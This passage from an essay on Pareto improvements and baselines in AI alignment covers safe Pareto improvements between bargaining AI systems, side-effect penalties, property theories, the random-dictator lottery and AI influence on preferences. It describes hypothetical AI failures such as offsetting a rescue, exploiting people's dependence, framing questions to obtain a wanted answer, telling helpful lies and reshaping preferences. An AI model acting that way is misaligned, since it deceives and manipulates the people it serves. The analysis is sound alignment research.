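The other way to avoid weighing one person's gains against another's is to give up completeness, the requirement that every pair of options be comparable. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to people and societies that don't meet this requirement. A planner, who could be an AI, then has a set of social utility functions and ranks one option above another only when every function does. Kurata and Nakamura explain that respect for unanimity requires each function to be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the set contains every possible weighting, the planner's ranking is the Pareto ranking.

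Designers can therefore choose how complete the ranking should be. They might agree only that one unit of B's utility is worth between 10 and 15 units of A's. In the split of 100, that rules out giving B less than 25 or more than about 56, because moving back inside those limits is better under every weighting in the range. The splits in between remain unranked against each other. A rough comparison may be much easier to agree on than an exact one, but it still weighs one person's gains against another's. Designers who reject all such comparisons cannot rule out any split from 0 to 100.

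Kurata and Nakamura consider people who are unsure of their own preferences, which would be common if an AI offered ways of life that nobody had tried. Suppose some people think policy P is better than policy Q, and everyone else can't decide. The usual Pareto principle doesn't rank the two policies. Kurata and Nakamura add a principle that if nobody thinks Q is at least as good as P, the planner must not think so either. They prove that the planner must then consider a weighted sum for every combination of utility functions that the individuals find plausible, so the planner can't make the ranking more complete by ignoring people's doubts.

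An incomplete ranking can compare very few pairs of options when many people are involved. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of everyone else, the chance that three people all prefer the same one is one in four. For ten people it is about one in 500, and for twenty about one in half a million. Real preferences are not independent, since nearly everyone wants cures for diseases, but the calculation shows why a rule that requires unanimity often can't rank two large projects.

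The order in which the AI finds improvements can then decide how the gains are split. Suppose an AI finds a way to produce the 100 units that gives A 90 and B 10, and a month later it finds a design that gives each of them 50. If the baseline moves forward after every step, the second design is no longer a Pareto improvement, because A would lose 40. If the AI had found the designs in the opposite order, the 90/10 design would have failed the test and the even split would have remained. Whoever decides which problem the AI works on first can therefore influence the split, even though every step passes the test.

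Keeping the original baseline prevents this but creates a different problem. An AI that may move between any options above that baseline could go from (50, 50) to (90, 10) and then to (45, 45). The Pareto ranking doesn't compare the options in either move, because one person gains and the other loses. Both people are still better off than at the baseline, but each has 5 less than at (50, 50). The AI could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse for everyone than one it has already given up, but then it would have to keep a record of its past options and restrict its choices accordingly.

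### Safe Pareto improvements

Game theorists have developed another way to help people without choosing a split. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative. If both representatives send armies to claim the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. Even brilliant strategists may end up at war, because each may expect the other to yield.

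The countries can agree to change their representatives' instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, and if both claim the desert, each must treat that result as equal to war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to play the same way. But when both claim the desert without armies, nobody fights, and each country gets 1 instead of the −3 it would have got from war. Every other result stays the same. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves each party at least as well off as the default would have, however the default would have turned out.

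The argument assumes that representatives never use a strategy when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the war was or to compare Aliceland's gain with Bobbesia's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, points out in its research agenda that the parties don't have to agree on a fair split, as they would under Nash bargaining or Kalai–Smorodinsky.

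The default determines the split. If Bobbesia's representative would have yielded under the old instructions, Bobbesia still gets 0 and Aliceland still gets 2. The change removes the waste from the conflict but leaves each party's bargaining strength the same.

Bargaining can also return when more than one safe improvement is available. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a second version of the new instructions under which Aliceland would annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides claimed it. Aliceland would prefer this version, while Bobbesia would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the difficulty, but suggest that a party can accept whichever version the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This still protects the party from war, although it may give the other side most of the benefit.

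Insisting on safety can also rule out gains that everyone would welcome in advance. In another of their examples, the default might end at (4, 0) or (0, 4). If these are equally likely, each party expects 2, and both would prefer a certain (3, 3). But switching to (3, 3) is not a safe improvement, because whoever would have got 4 would get only 3. The parties could switch only by relying on estimates of what would have happened.

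### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether each party would want to take part. They replace the representatives with computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot gives their users payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

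A program can include a routine for renegotiation. It first works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out instead. A more flexible version lets each program propose a set of acceptable improvements, which makes agreement more likely.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, no party has reason to refuse improvements up to a minimum level, so this kind of renegotiation can guarantee everyone that level. A party's minimum is its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each user. In the split of 100, it is zero for each person, because giving everything to either person is Pareto-optimal. The guarantee protects people from outcomes worse than total surrender, such as a destructive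 war, but it doesn't entitle A or B to any share of the money. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the parties may do no better than this minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

The most important assumption is that nobody expects others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the assumptions that still need work. An opponent that refuses to take part might bargain harder against anyone known to accept improvements. Parties might also make larger demands because they expect renegotiation to save them from the consequences. For example, an AI might demand 60% of a resource instead of the 50% it would have demanded without that protection. Renegotiation would still improve on the original strategies, but those strategies would have become more aggressive. Another difficulty is that when programs can read each other's code,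 threats become more credible as well as promises, as the Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

### Later results

More recent work gives the parties more ways to reach safe improvements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to someone who chooses which game others will play, as an AI might when designing a market or voting system. That person can sometimes show that one game is better for everyone than another without predicting how the players will behave in either.

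*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets players pay each other. In its version of the game of Chicken, two players each get −9 if neither gives way and 3 if both do. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but they would never choose this on their own. The players agree to play a symbolic version of the game first and let its result determine their real actions and payments. If only the second player gives way in the symbolic game, that player concedes completely in the real one and the first pays them 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

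Sauerberg and Oesterheld choose the actions and payments so that each payoff moves halfway from its old value to 5. So −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. For the players' decisions, halving every gap to 5 is only a change of scale, like multiplying B's utility by ten, so they should play the symbolic game as they would have played the original.

Preserving the balance in this way can be wasteful. In another of their games, one of the default outcomes is (4, 0). The players could reach (5, 5), but giving the second player 5 in that case would change the structure of the game and could change how they play. The safe improvement is (5, 0), which they reach by moving to (5, 5) and having the second player destroy 5 units. Without this option, the game would have no safe improvement of this kind. The second player gives up 5 units that they could have kept without reducing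 the first player's payoff.

Their broadest result brings in an outsider who buys a financial contract whose value depends on how the symbolic game ends. Safe improvements then exist in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. Under stronger assumptions, the players can reach the largest possible total while keeping the original structure of the game. But adding up different people's payoffs is meaningful only if the payoffs share a unit. Money can be that unit for companies that value every pound equally. Treating a pound as worth the same to a rich person and a poor person means making the comparison that Robbins called a value judgment.

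All these methods also need a default contest whose result they can improve, such as one between two AI systems negotiating for rival states. If a single AI discovers a cure that nobody was competing for, there is no such contest, and the AI's designers would have to decide who receives the cure first.

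## Better off compared with what?

When there is no existing conflict to use as a starting point, an AI's designers must choose the baseline, and their choice can determine whether an act counts as a Pareto improvement.

Suppose an AI could run a country's farms without labourers. Ada owns most of the land, and her grandfather took some of it by force from Chloe's family. Ben owns a small farm, and Chloe works for wages on Ada's land. If the AI takes over, Ada's welfare in twenty years will be 12, Ben's 6 and Chloe's 4.

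| Baseline | Ada | Ben | Chloe | Verdict on the AI's plan (12, 6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is now | 8 | 5 | 3 | Pareto improvement |
| In twenty years, without this AI | 9 | 7 | 5 | Ben and Chloe lose |
| In twenty years, with a rival's AI | 10 | 2 | 1 | Pareto improvement |
| The stolen land returned | 5 | 5 | 6 | Chloe loses |

The present, Drexler's baseline, is the only one of the four baselines that anyone can observe. Over twenty years it is also easy to meet. If incomes grow by 2% a year, they rise by almost half, so an AI could take nearly all the growth for its owner, leave everyone else a penny richer than today, and still meet the standard. The present can also be too strict a baseline. If Ben has an incurable illness, he will be worse off in twenty years under every plan, including doing nothing, so a filter that uses today's welfare would reject them all.

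Comparing the plan with the future without this AI avoids both mistakes. One example is davidad's baseline of a world without superintelligence. The comparison depends on a forecast that nobody can check afterwards, because that future never happens. Many people alive today would die in that future, and Nick Bostrom uses this fact to argue about how soon to build superintelligence.

A developer would find it most convenient to compare its AI with the one a rival would build. Suppose two laboratories each believe that the public would have a welfare of 3 under its own AI, 2 under the other's and 5 if neither built one. Each can call its project a Pareto improvement on the other's, even though both believe the public would be better off if neither went ahead. The comparison is sound only if the rival really would go ahead, and that depends partly on what the laboratory making the claim does.

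### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers met a small version of this problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. One remedy is to lower the agent's score more the further the world moves from a baseline. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three baselines in simple grid worlds.

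The starting-state baseline is the world at the moment the agent begins. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a person who wants to eat it, while the agent has a task elsewhere. Eating the sushi would change the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the plate off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline and incurs a penalty. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a failure called offsetting.

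At every step, the stepwise-inaction baseline compares acting now with doing nothing now. Alexander Turner and colleagues used it in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalised for breaking it. But in a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping on a windy day. Once the door is open, the wind will break a vase unless the agent acts, so the stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to go back and shut the door.

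These penalties count every departure from the baseline, good or bad, whereas a Pareto requirement counts only losses. An AI bound by a Pareto requirement therefore has no reason to undo a rescue, but it may still be allowed to. If the baseline is the world without the AI, an AI that cures a patient at age 50 could withdraw the medicine at 60, and the patient would be no worse off than if the AI had never existed.

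A stepwise baseline forbids this, but it works poorly when people depend on the AI. Suppose an AI has run a city's electricity for ten years and nobody else knows how to. If it did nothing this afternoon, the lights would go out. It could raise everyone's bills tenfold and still leave them better off than in a blackout. The more people depend on the AI, the lower the stepwise baseline falls, and the more the AI can take from them while still leaving them above it.

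Later research moved closer to measuring welfare. In 2022, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed an agent whose reward included the future rewards that others in the same environment could expect. davidad returned to the baseline problem at a much larger scale in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He notes that his penalty for departing from a future without powerful AI would by default give the system a reason to take control of irrelevant things to keep them on the predicted path, as in the sushi problem.

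His remedy is to make the AI deeply uncertain about human behaviour. It would plan for the worst case among many possibilities, without assigning probabilities to what people will do. Any attempt to steer people might then push them further from the status quo, so leaving them alone becomes the surest way to limit divergence. A commenter asked how davidad would define divergence, since an AI that does anything useful will have countless small effects on the future. The replies didn't include a definition.

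### The slaveholder's loss

These engineering problems would remain even if everyone agreed that the present distribution was fair. In the farm example, the distribution is unfair because it includes stolen land. Returning that land would change the three people's welfare from 8, 5 and 3 to 5, 5 and 6. An AI limited to Pareto improvements on the present could not return the land, because Ada would lose 3.

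Amartya Sen made a related charge against Pareto optimality in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). An economy can be Pareto optimal while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve, if nobody can feed the starving without reducing the pleasures of the rich. He wrote that a Pareto-optimal society can still be "perfectly disgusting". Pareto improvements have the same problem. Abolishing slavery frees the enslaved but costs the slaveholder his income, so it isn't a Pareto improvement compared with the day before.

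Compensation could make the abolition of slavery a Pareto improvement. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), the economist Peter Boettke argues that reformers who start from the status quo must offer the privileged the present value of the income they expect to lose, and must be able to commit to paying it. If a slaveholder expects £10 a year indefinitely and the interest rate is 5%, that comes to £200. For the change to be a Pareto improvement, whoever pays must not end up worse off either. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament granted the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing, and taxpayers bore the cost. Taxpayers who valued abolition at less than their share of the bill ended up worse off. To avoid this, the enslaved people would have had to pay for their own freedom.

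Boettke was defending the approach of James Buchanan, an American economist who based politics on agreement. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) writes that "we start from here, from where we are," rather than from an idealised world with a different history. In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he denies that this defends existing arrangements, and he expects nearly everyone to prefer some alternative. He argues that any change has to begin with existing rights, since no others are available to enforce.

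Buchanan also explains why the privileged might agree to lose something. In his example, two people living in anarchy keep 10 and 2 units after the costs of fighting. After agreeing to disarm, they have 15 and 7. Years later, the richer person suspects that a return to anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. He may accept a new division of 13 and 9 to make the peace more secure, since he would lose 2 units from his present holdings but have 7 more than in the anarchy he fears. If he cares only about his average result, and the new division removes the danger, he should accept if he thinks the chance of collapse is otherwise above about 22%.

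A slaveholder who fears a revolt might accept abolition for the same reason. So Buchanan's status quo includes what people expect to happen as well as current conditions. In a later chapter, *Beyond Pragmatism*, he writes of an "evolving status quo" from which people can predict alternative futures. But this makes reform depend on the balance of force, because the slaveholder has no such reason to give anything up if the enslaved have no prospect of a successful revolt. Buchanan's method could even produce slavery. Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) notes that he thought it conceptually possible for people to give up their personhood in exchange for less fighting.

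Powerful AI weakens Buchanan's argument in one respect. Reformers have to start from the status quo because they need the cooperation of people who can block them, but an AI that could carry out abolition over the slaveholder's objections would not need his cooperation. Buchanan's method also becomes more dangerous if one party controls such an AI. That party could expect to keep nearly everything in a fight, and a bargain based on that expectation could leave everyone else with barely more than nothing. Buchanan's worry about authority remains, because someone has to decide which holdings were fair if an AI doesn't start from existing ones.

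### Putting rights into the baseline

Two philosophers tried to say which holdings count by adapting John Locke's condition on taking land from the commons. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick allowed people to take unowned things as long as this leaves nobody worse off than if the things had stayed free for everyone to use. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from widely available materials may sell it only on her own terms, because others are no worse off than if she had never made it.

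An AI developer with a cure for cancer is like the researcher. Under Nozick's test, it could charge any price, or refuse to sell, without making anyone worse off. If it had bought the entire supply of an essential ingredient, it would be like the owner of the water hole.

Nozick's test doesn't make stolen land legitimate, because his theory also requires people to rectify past injustice. He didn't work out how, but as a rule of thumb he suggested organising society to make the least well-off group as well off as possible. That would go much further than a Pareto improvement on the present.

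David Gauthier applied the condition to bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). On his view, a person may not bring into a bargain anything gained by making others worse off than they would be if that person were absent. Pushing someone into a river makes them worse off in this sense, but failing to rescue someone who fell in on their own does not, because they would have drowned without you too. The slaveholder's income comes from people who would be better off without him, so it doesn't belong in the baseline and he can't demand compensation for losing it.

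Gauthier rejected Buchanan's starting point because he doubted that agreements made under coercion would last. In his parable, masters tired of paying for coercion free their slaves in exchange for a promise of willing service. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. This argument is practical as well as moral, but it holds only while the weaker party can break the agreement. An AI might be able to enforce such an agreement forever.

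Both tests leave out alternatives. G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with land that nobody owns. Ada might leave Ben better off by fencing a common field and hiring him, even though he would have done better if he had fenced it first or they had owned it together. Similarly, a company that builds superintelligence might leave everyone better off than if nobody had built it, but worse off than if many countries had built it jointly.

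In the farm example, Gauthier's test removes the stolen land from Ada's baseline. An AI would still need to know how much of the family's present wealth came from that land, whether to count rent since the theft, and whether Chloe is the right person to receive it. Nozick, Gauthier and Cohen would give it different instructions. Designers could follow one of them to decide which losses to ignore, but they would then be adopting a theory of property that many people reject.

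### Boundaries as the place to walk away to

In bargaining theory, the baseline is the disagreement point. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that utility theory doesn't supply this baseline. Adding a constant to all of someone's utilities doesn't change their choices, so no outcome is naturally zero, and the disagreement point sets the zero.

Critch notes that in real negotiations the disagreement point, meaning what happens if no deal is reached, can change. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of simply going home. Nash had noticed this problem by 1953. Sebenius mentions in *BATNAs in negotiation* that game theorists also call disagreement points "threat" points, which fits because threats can change them.

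Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, both value every unit equally, and each gets nothing without a deal. Nash bargaining gives them 50 each. If A can credibly threaten to make B lose 40 units if they fail to agree, B's disagreement point falls to −40, and the rule gives A 70 and B 30. If A would also lose 10 by carrying out the threat, A still gets 65, and because they reach a deal, the threat is never carried out.

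Critch's solution is to look for protection that already exists. A wall, a skin or a border may be strong enough to retreat behind. If it isn't, there may be a social convention against crossing it. Without one, the parties might have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing what positions they would occupy. With those protections, A can't make the threat, and the split goes back to 50 each.

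Boundaries are easier to describe than fair shares, and they rule out the slaveholder's position because he keeps it by violating other people's boundaries. But they protect Ada's stolen land as firmly as Ben's honestly acquired farm unless someone first decides who should own what. They also leave people with very unequal alternatives if they refuse a deal. A tenant who can't pay next month's rent must take the first offer, while a billionaire can wait years for a better one.

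A boundary protects people from a much stronger party only as well as it is enforced. In the comments on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that when a negotiation fails, the parties may cross one set of boundaries and then bargain again behind tighter and less comfortable ones. A powerful AI could repeat this until people had very little left within their boundaries. Critch's proposal therefore works best alongside something like davidad's night watchman, which would enforce the boundaries while people bargained.

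### The fanatic in the lottery

davidad's random-dictator baseline avoids theories of property altogether. The critic who objected that a fanatic might win was Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals designers should give an AI. His target is the original version, in which the winner can choose anything.

In a group of ten people, nine value a decent outcome at 10, a world without AI at 0, and torment at −1000. The tenth is a fanatic who would have the AI torment the others. Each of the nine faces a nine-in-ten chance of a decent outcome and a one-in-ten chance of torment, which is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 1000 = -91$. Compared with that gamble, any outcome they value above −91 is an improvement for them, including many far worse than having no AI.

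Now suppose there is a lesser punishment that the nine value at −50. The fanatic values torment at 10, the lesser punishment at 5 and the decent outcome at 0, so the lottery is worth 1 to him. All ten would prefer the lesser punishment for certain to the lottery, so hurting nine of the ten people is a Pareto improvement over the random-dictator baseline.

Nash bargaining would do somewhat better for the nine, since it can combine a decent outcome with some chance of the lesser punishment. The result depends on how cruel the fanatic would be if he won:

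| Value of torment to each of the nine | Value of the lottery to each of them | Chance of lesser punishment under Nash bargaining | Their expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | −91 | 35% | −10.9 |
| −2000 | −191 | 52% | −20.9 |
| −5000 | −491 | 100% | −50 |

In every row the nine would prefer the world without AI. The fanatic's valuations are the same throughout, and he gets more only because what he might do to the others is worse. Cederborg describes the same pattern in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, writing that the more serious the harm people want to inflict, the more the others will give them to avoid it. If the disagreement point were instead the world without AI, and the fanatic valued that at 0 too, Nash bargaining would reduce the chance of the lesser punishment to under 2% and leave each of the nine with about 9.

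Population size matters only through its effect on the share of fanatics. If one person in ten is a fanatic, the lottery becomes worse than no AI once torment is worse than −90. The threshold is −990 for one in a hundred, −9,990 for one in a thousand, and about −80 billion for a single fanatic among eight billion people. But if the number of fanatics grows in proportion to the population, a larger population doesn't reduce the danger.

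Whether a tiny minority can dominate the lottery therefore depends on how bad an outcome can get. If nothing can be worse than −1000 for anyone, fanatics can't push the lottery's value below zero unless they make up about 1% of the population. Cederborg doubts that such a limit would help, because a clever AI would be very good at finding ways to hurt people. His conclusion holds only if people's utilities fall as fast as the AI's ingenuity grows, which is uncertain. But the fanatics don't have to be astronomically rare. If one person in a thousand were a fanatic, a torment a thousand times as bad as a decent outcome is good would be enough to bring the lottery's value down to about zero.

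This resembles a threat, although the fanatic never has to make one. In an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in which Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he is likely to find the world worse than if Alice had never been in it, so Gauthier's condition would exclude her threat. Alice has to make her threat believable, while the lottery gives the fanatic a one-in-ten chance of carrying out his wishes. The lottery also rewards anyone who can convince the AI that they hold such wishes.

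Threats that people carry out could do great harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if harms and benefits weigh equally, devoting 1% of all resources to the worst possible threats would reduce the value of the future by two percentage points. If harms weigh a hundred times as much, the same 1% would make the future worse than nothing. They add that the result of any bargain depends on the parties' power and on what happens if they don't agree, both of which can change over time. An actor that expects a negotiation over AI has a reason to improve its position before the baseline date.

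Removing the lottery would take away the fanatic's advantage, but Cederborg shows that it would also leave minorities unprotected. If an AI does whatever a majority prefers, a united 51% could make it hurt the other 49% as much as possible, even if they only mildly liked the idea. With the lottery, the majority would have to bargain, because the minority would have a 49% chance of deciding.

davidad's narrower version of the lottery rules out the lesser punishment, because −50 is below the 0 of a world without superintelligence. Cederborg accepts that this is an important difference, but argues that among billions of people no option would pass. The protection also depends on the forecast of the world without superintelligence. If that world would be a war that everyone values at −60, the lesser punishment is permitted again.

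## Who counts as "everyone", and by what measure are they better off?

Even with an agreed baseline, an AI can't tell whether a change makes anyone worse off until someone decides whose welfare counts and how to measure it. Economists usually measure it by how fully people's preferences are satisfied. Hausman and McPherson (1998) describe Pareto optimality in these terms in *Economics and ethics*, and according to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), economists generally define a person's utility the same way.

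To conclude that everyone is better off because everyone prefers a change, we have to assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, point out that economists make this assumption before they state the Pareto principle. The usual defence is to ask who could judge people's needs better than they do themselves or, in Albert and Hahnel's version, what other person, group or "omniscient entity" you would rather trust. This defence is strong when the alternative judge is a government official, but an AI might one day know a patient's body and habits better than the patient does.

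### A patient who refuses blood

Suppose Ruth, a Jehovah's Witness, needs an operation that she probably won't survive without a blood transfusion. She refuses the transfusion because she believes God forbids it. An AI runs the hospital.

If the AI goes by her actual preferences, giving her blood makes her worse off. The AI can learn those preferences by asking, but the answer can depend on how it asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that one person's judgments can fluctuate over time even when nothing else changes. An AI that needed a particular answer could therefore choose the wording and timing of its question to get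 it.

Informed preferences are what Ruth would want if she had the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. If she refused the transfusion because she thought most donated blood carried HIV, correcting the mistake would probably change her mind, and this measure would count the transfusion as a gain. Her actual reason, that God forbids transfusions, is harder to classify as a mistake. An atheist might expect her to give up that belief if she were fully informed, but another Witness might expect even her surgeon to adopt it with full information. Whoever programs the AI to use informed preferences must either decide whether God forbids transfusions or have the AI leave religious beliefs as they are.

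If we judge Ruth's welfare by things like health and length of life, regardless of how much she values them, the transfusion makes her better off.

If an AI filters its actions by both of davidad's standards, people's own lights and impersonal well-being, what it may do for Ruth depends on what would have happened without it:

| Without the AI | The AI gives her blood | The AI withholds blood |
|---|---|---|
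| The doctors respect her refusal and she dies | She loses by her own lights | No change |
| The doctors transfuse her anyway and she lives | No change | She loses by the outside standard |

In both cases the AI has to continue the hospital's existing practice, whether or not that practice is good, because any change would make Ruth worse off by one of the two standards. davidad asks only that plans come "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, but to judge which change comes closest, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give Ruth's faith relative to her life. An AI could avoid the conflict by inventing a blood substitute that her religion permits. She would then do at least as well by both standards in either case, and better by one.

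The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that getting what they prefer doesn't always make people better off, because people sometimes want things for the sake of others, and false beliefs can lead them to want what is bad for them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), they conclude that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences, but that economists can still treat preferences as evidence of it. The evidence is reliable when people are pursuing their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

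Ruth might fail the first condition if she refuses out of duty and expects nothing for herself. But if she expects to live forever because she obeyed, she is looking after her own interests. So the AI would need to know her religious beliefs to decide whether her refusal is evidence about her welfare.

*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson haven't shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough evidence of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues instead that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. The dispute matters more for an AI than it did for economists. If preferences are only evidence of welfare, better evidence can outweigh them, and an AI with enough medical data could conclude that a person is wrong about their own good.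 If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, the data can show the person what their options are, but no amount of data about their health can override their informed preferences.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, favour outside standards. They want developers to judge an AI's clinical recommendation by what happens to patients, because people reward AI systems for agreeing with them even when correction would help. But they warn that an AI that aims only at good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies, since inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. An AI scored on Ruth's survival would have a reason to tell her that the bag contained salt water. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint that good outcomes can't override. They also let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, so the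 standard still depends partly on Ruth's preferences.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Some preferences seem to deserve less trust than Ruth's. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people unintentionally adjust to what they can get. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is less frustrated than before, so he counts as better off if we measure well-being by satisfied preferences, although he still has no grapes.

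In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen described a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, that asked widows and widowers in Singur, near Calcutta, about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows said so, although Sen thought widows were generally more deprived. An AI that relied on such answers could have moved food from the widows to the widowers and recorded no loss, as long as the widows kept saying they were well.

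Repetition makes this worse. Suppose people get used to any small loss within a year, and an AI checks once a year whether they feel worse off than at the last check. It could take a little from them every year for decades, and nobody would feel worse off at any check.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who has worked with Sen, describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men received and with no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, because she took this to be how things were. Better information might not change her mind, since she already knew what the men earned. She would also pass the tests of mental capacity that doctors use for informed consent, because she could understand her situation and make decisions.

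Nussbaum measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment. People don't choose this measure themselves, but it leaves them free to decline what is on offer. On this view, someone who has plenty of food and chooses to fast is much better off than someone who is starving. Ruth is well off in this respect if she could have the transfusion and is free to refuse it. Forcing it on her, unlike respecting her refusal, takes away a capability.

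This handles Ruth's case better than the other measures do, but it makes a Pareto requirement stricter. If losing an option counts as a loss, an AI that made cash obsolete would make people worse off even if they never used cash. Someone also has to write the list, and the people it is meant to protect may disagree with it. Elster's approach has a different drawback. He distinguishes unconsciously adapting from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might. The widow and the monk may give identical answers, so an AI would have to find out how each came to want so little.

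### When the AI can change what people want

Poverty changes people's preferences without anyone planning it. An AI could deliberately change people's preferences to match what they already have, which might be easier than satisfying their current ones. Everyone would then be better off as measured by their new preferences.

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* suggested that AI-powered "memetic warfare" could leave all humans effectively insane, and asked how anyone could tell that an AI's arguments were misleading people about values without first specifying what human values are. davidad replied that his boxed superintelligence would argue only that its plan meets a formal specification. People would settle the moral questions while drafting that specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. He expected the penalty for diverging from the status quo to steer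 the search away from propaganda.

That might prevent deliberate persuasion, but useful services also change what people want. A good teacher's pupils come to enjoy books that once bored them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule called ParetoUD, short for Pareto *unambiguous desirability*, that would allow some influence of this kind. It applies the Pareto test to the different people that one person might become.

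Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model of decision-making. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the AI receives a reward. Usually a fixed function sets the rewards, but they let the function vary with $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world, so the person can rate the same event highly today and poorly next year.

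A policy $\pi$ is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. To see how a policy looks to one version of the person, hold $\theta$ fixed and add up the rewards that this version would give to everything that happens over $H$ steps:

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \text{expected value of } \; r_\theta(1) + r_\theta(2) + \dots + r_\theta(H),$$

where $r_\theta(k)$ is this version's rating of what happens at step $k$ when the AI follows $\pi$.

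A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. A cognitive state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. So every self that the AI could produce has to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. As with any filter of this kind, inaction always passes.

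Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition. Among the policies that pass the first, the AI must choose a Pareto-optimal one, treating the person's possible selves as if they were different people. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Stuck Taylor would be happy with either career, cook Taylor prefers cooking and teacher Taylor prefers teaching, but all three agree that staying stuck is worst. Encouraging either career passes the first condition, and the second rules out doing nothing. The rule doesn't determine which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work might divide the gains fairly among the selves, but they value the current version because it never compares one self's ratings with another's.

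### Bob, Derek and eight objectives

In their main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The original Bob rates each showing at −100, and the conspiracy-minded Bob rates it at 100. If the AI does nothing, Bob goes back to his original state.

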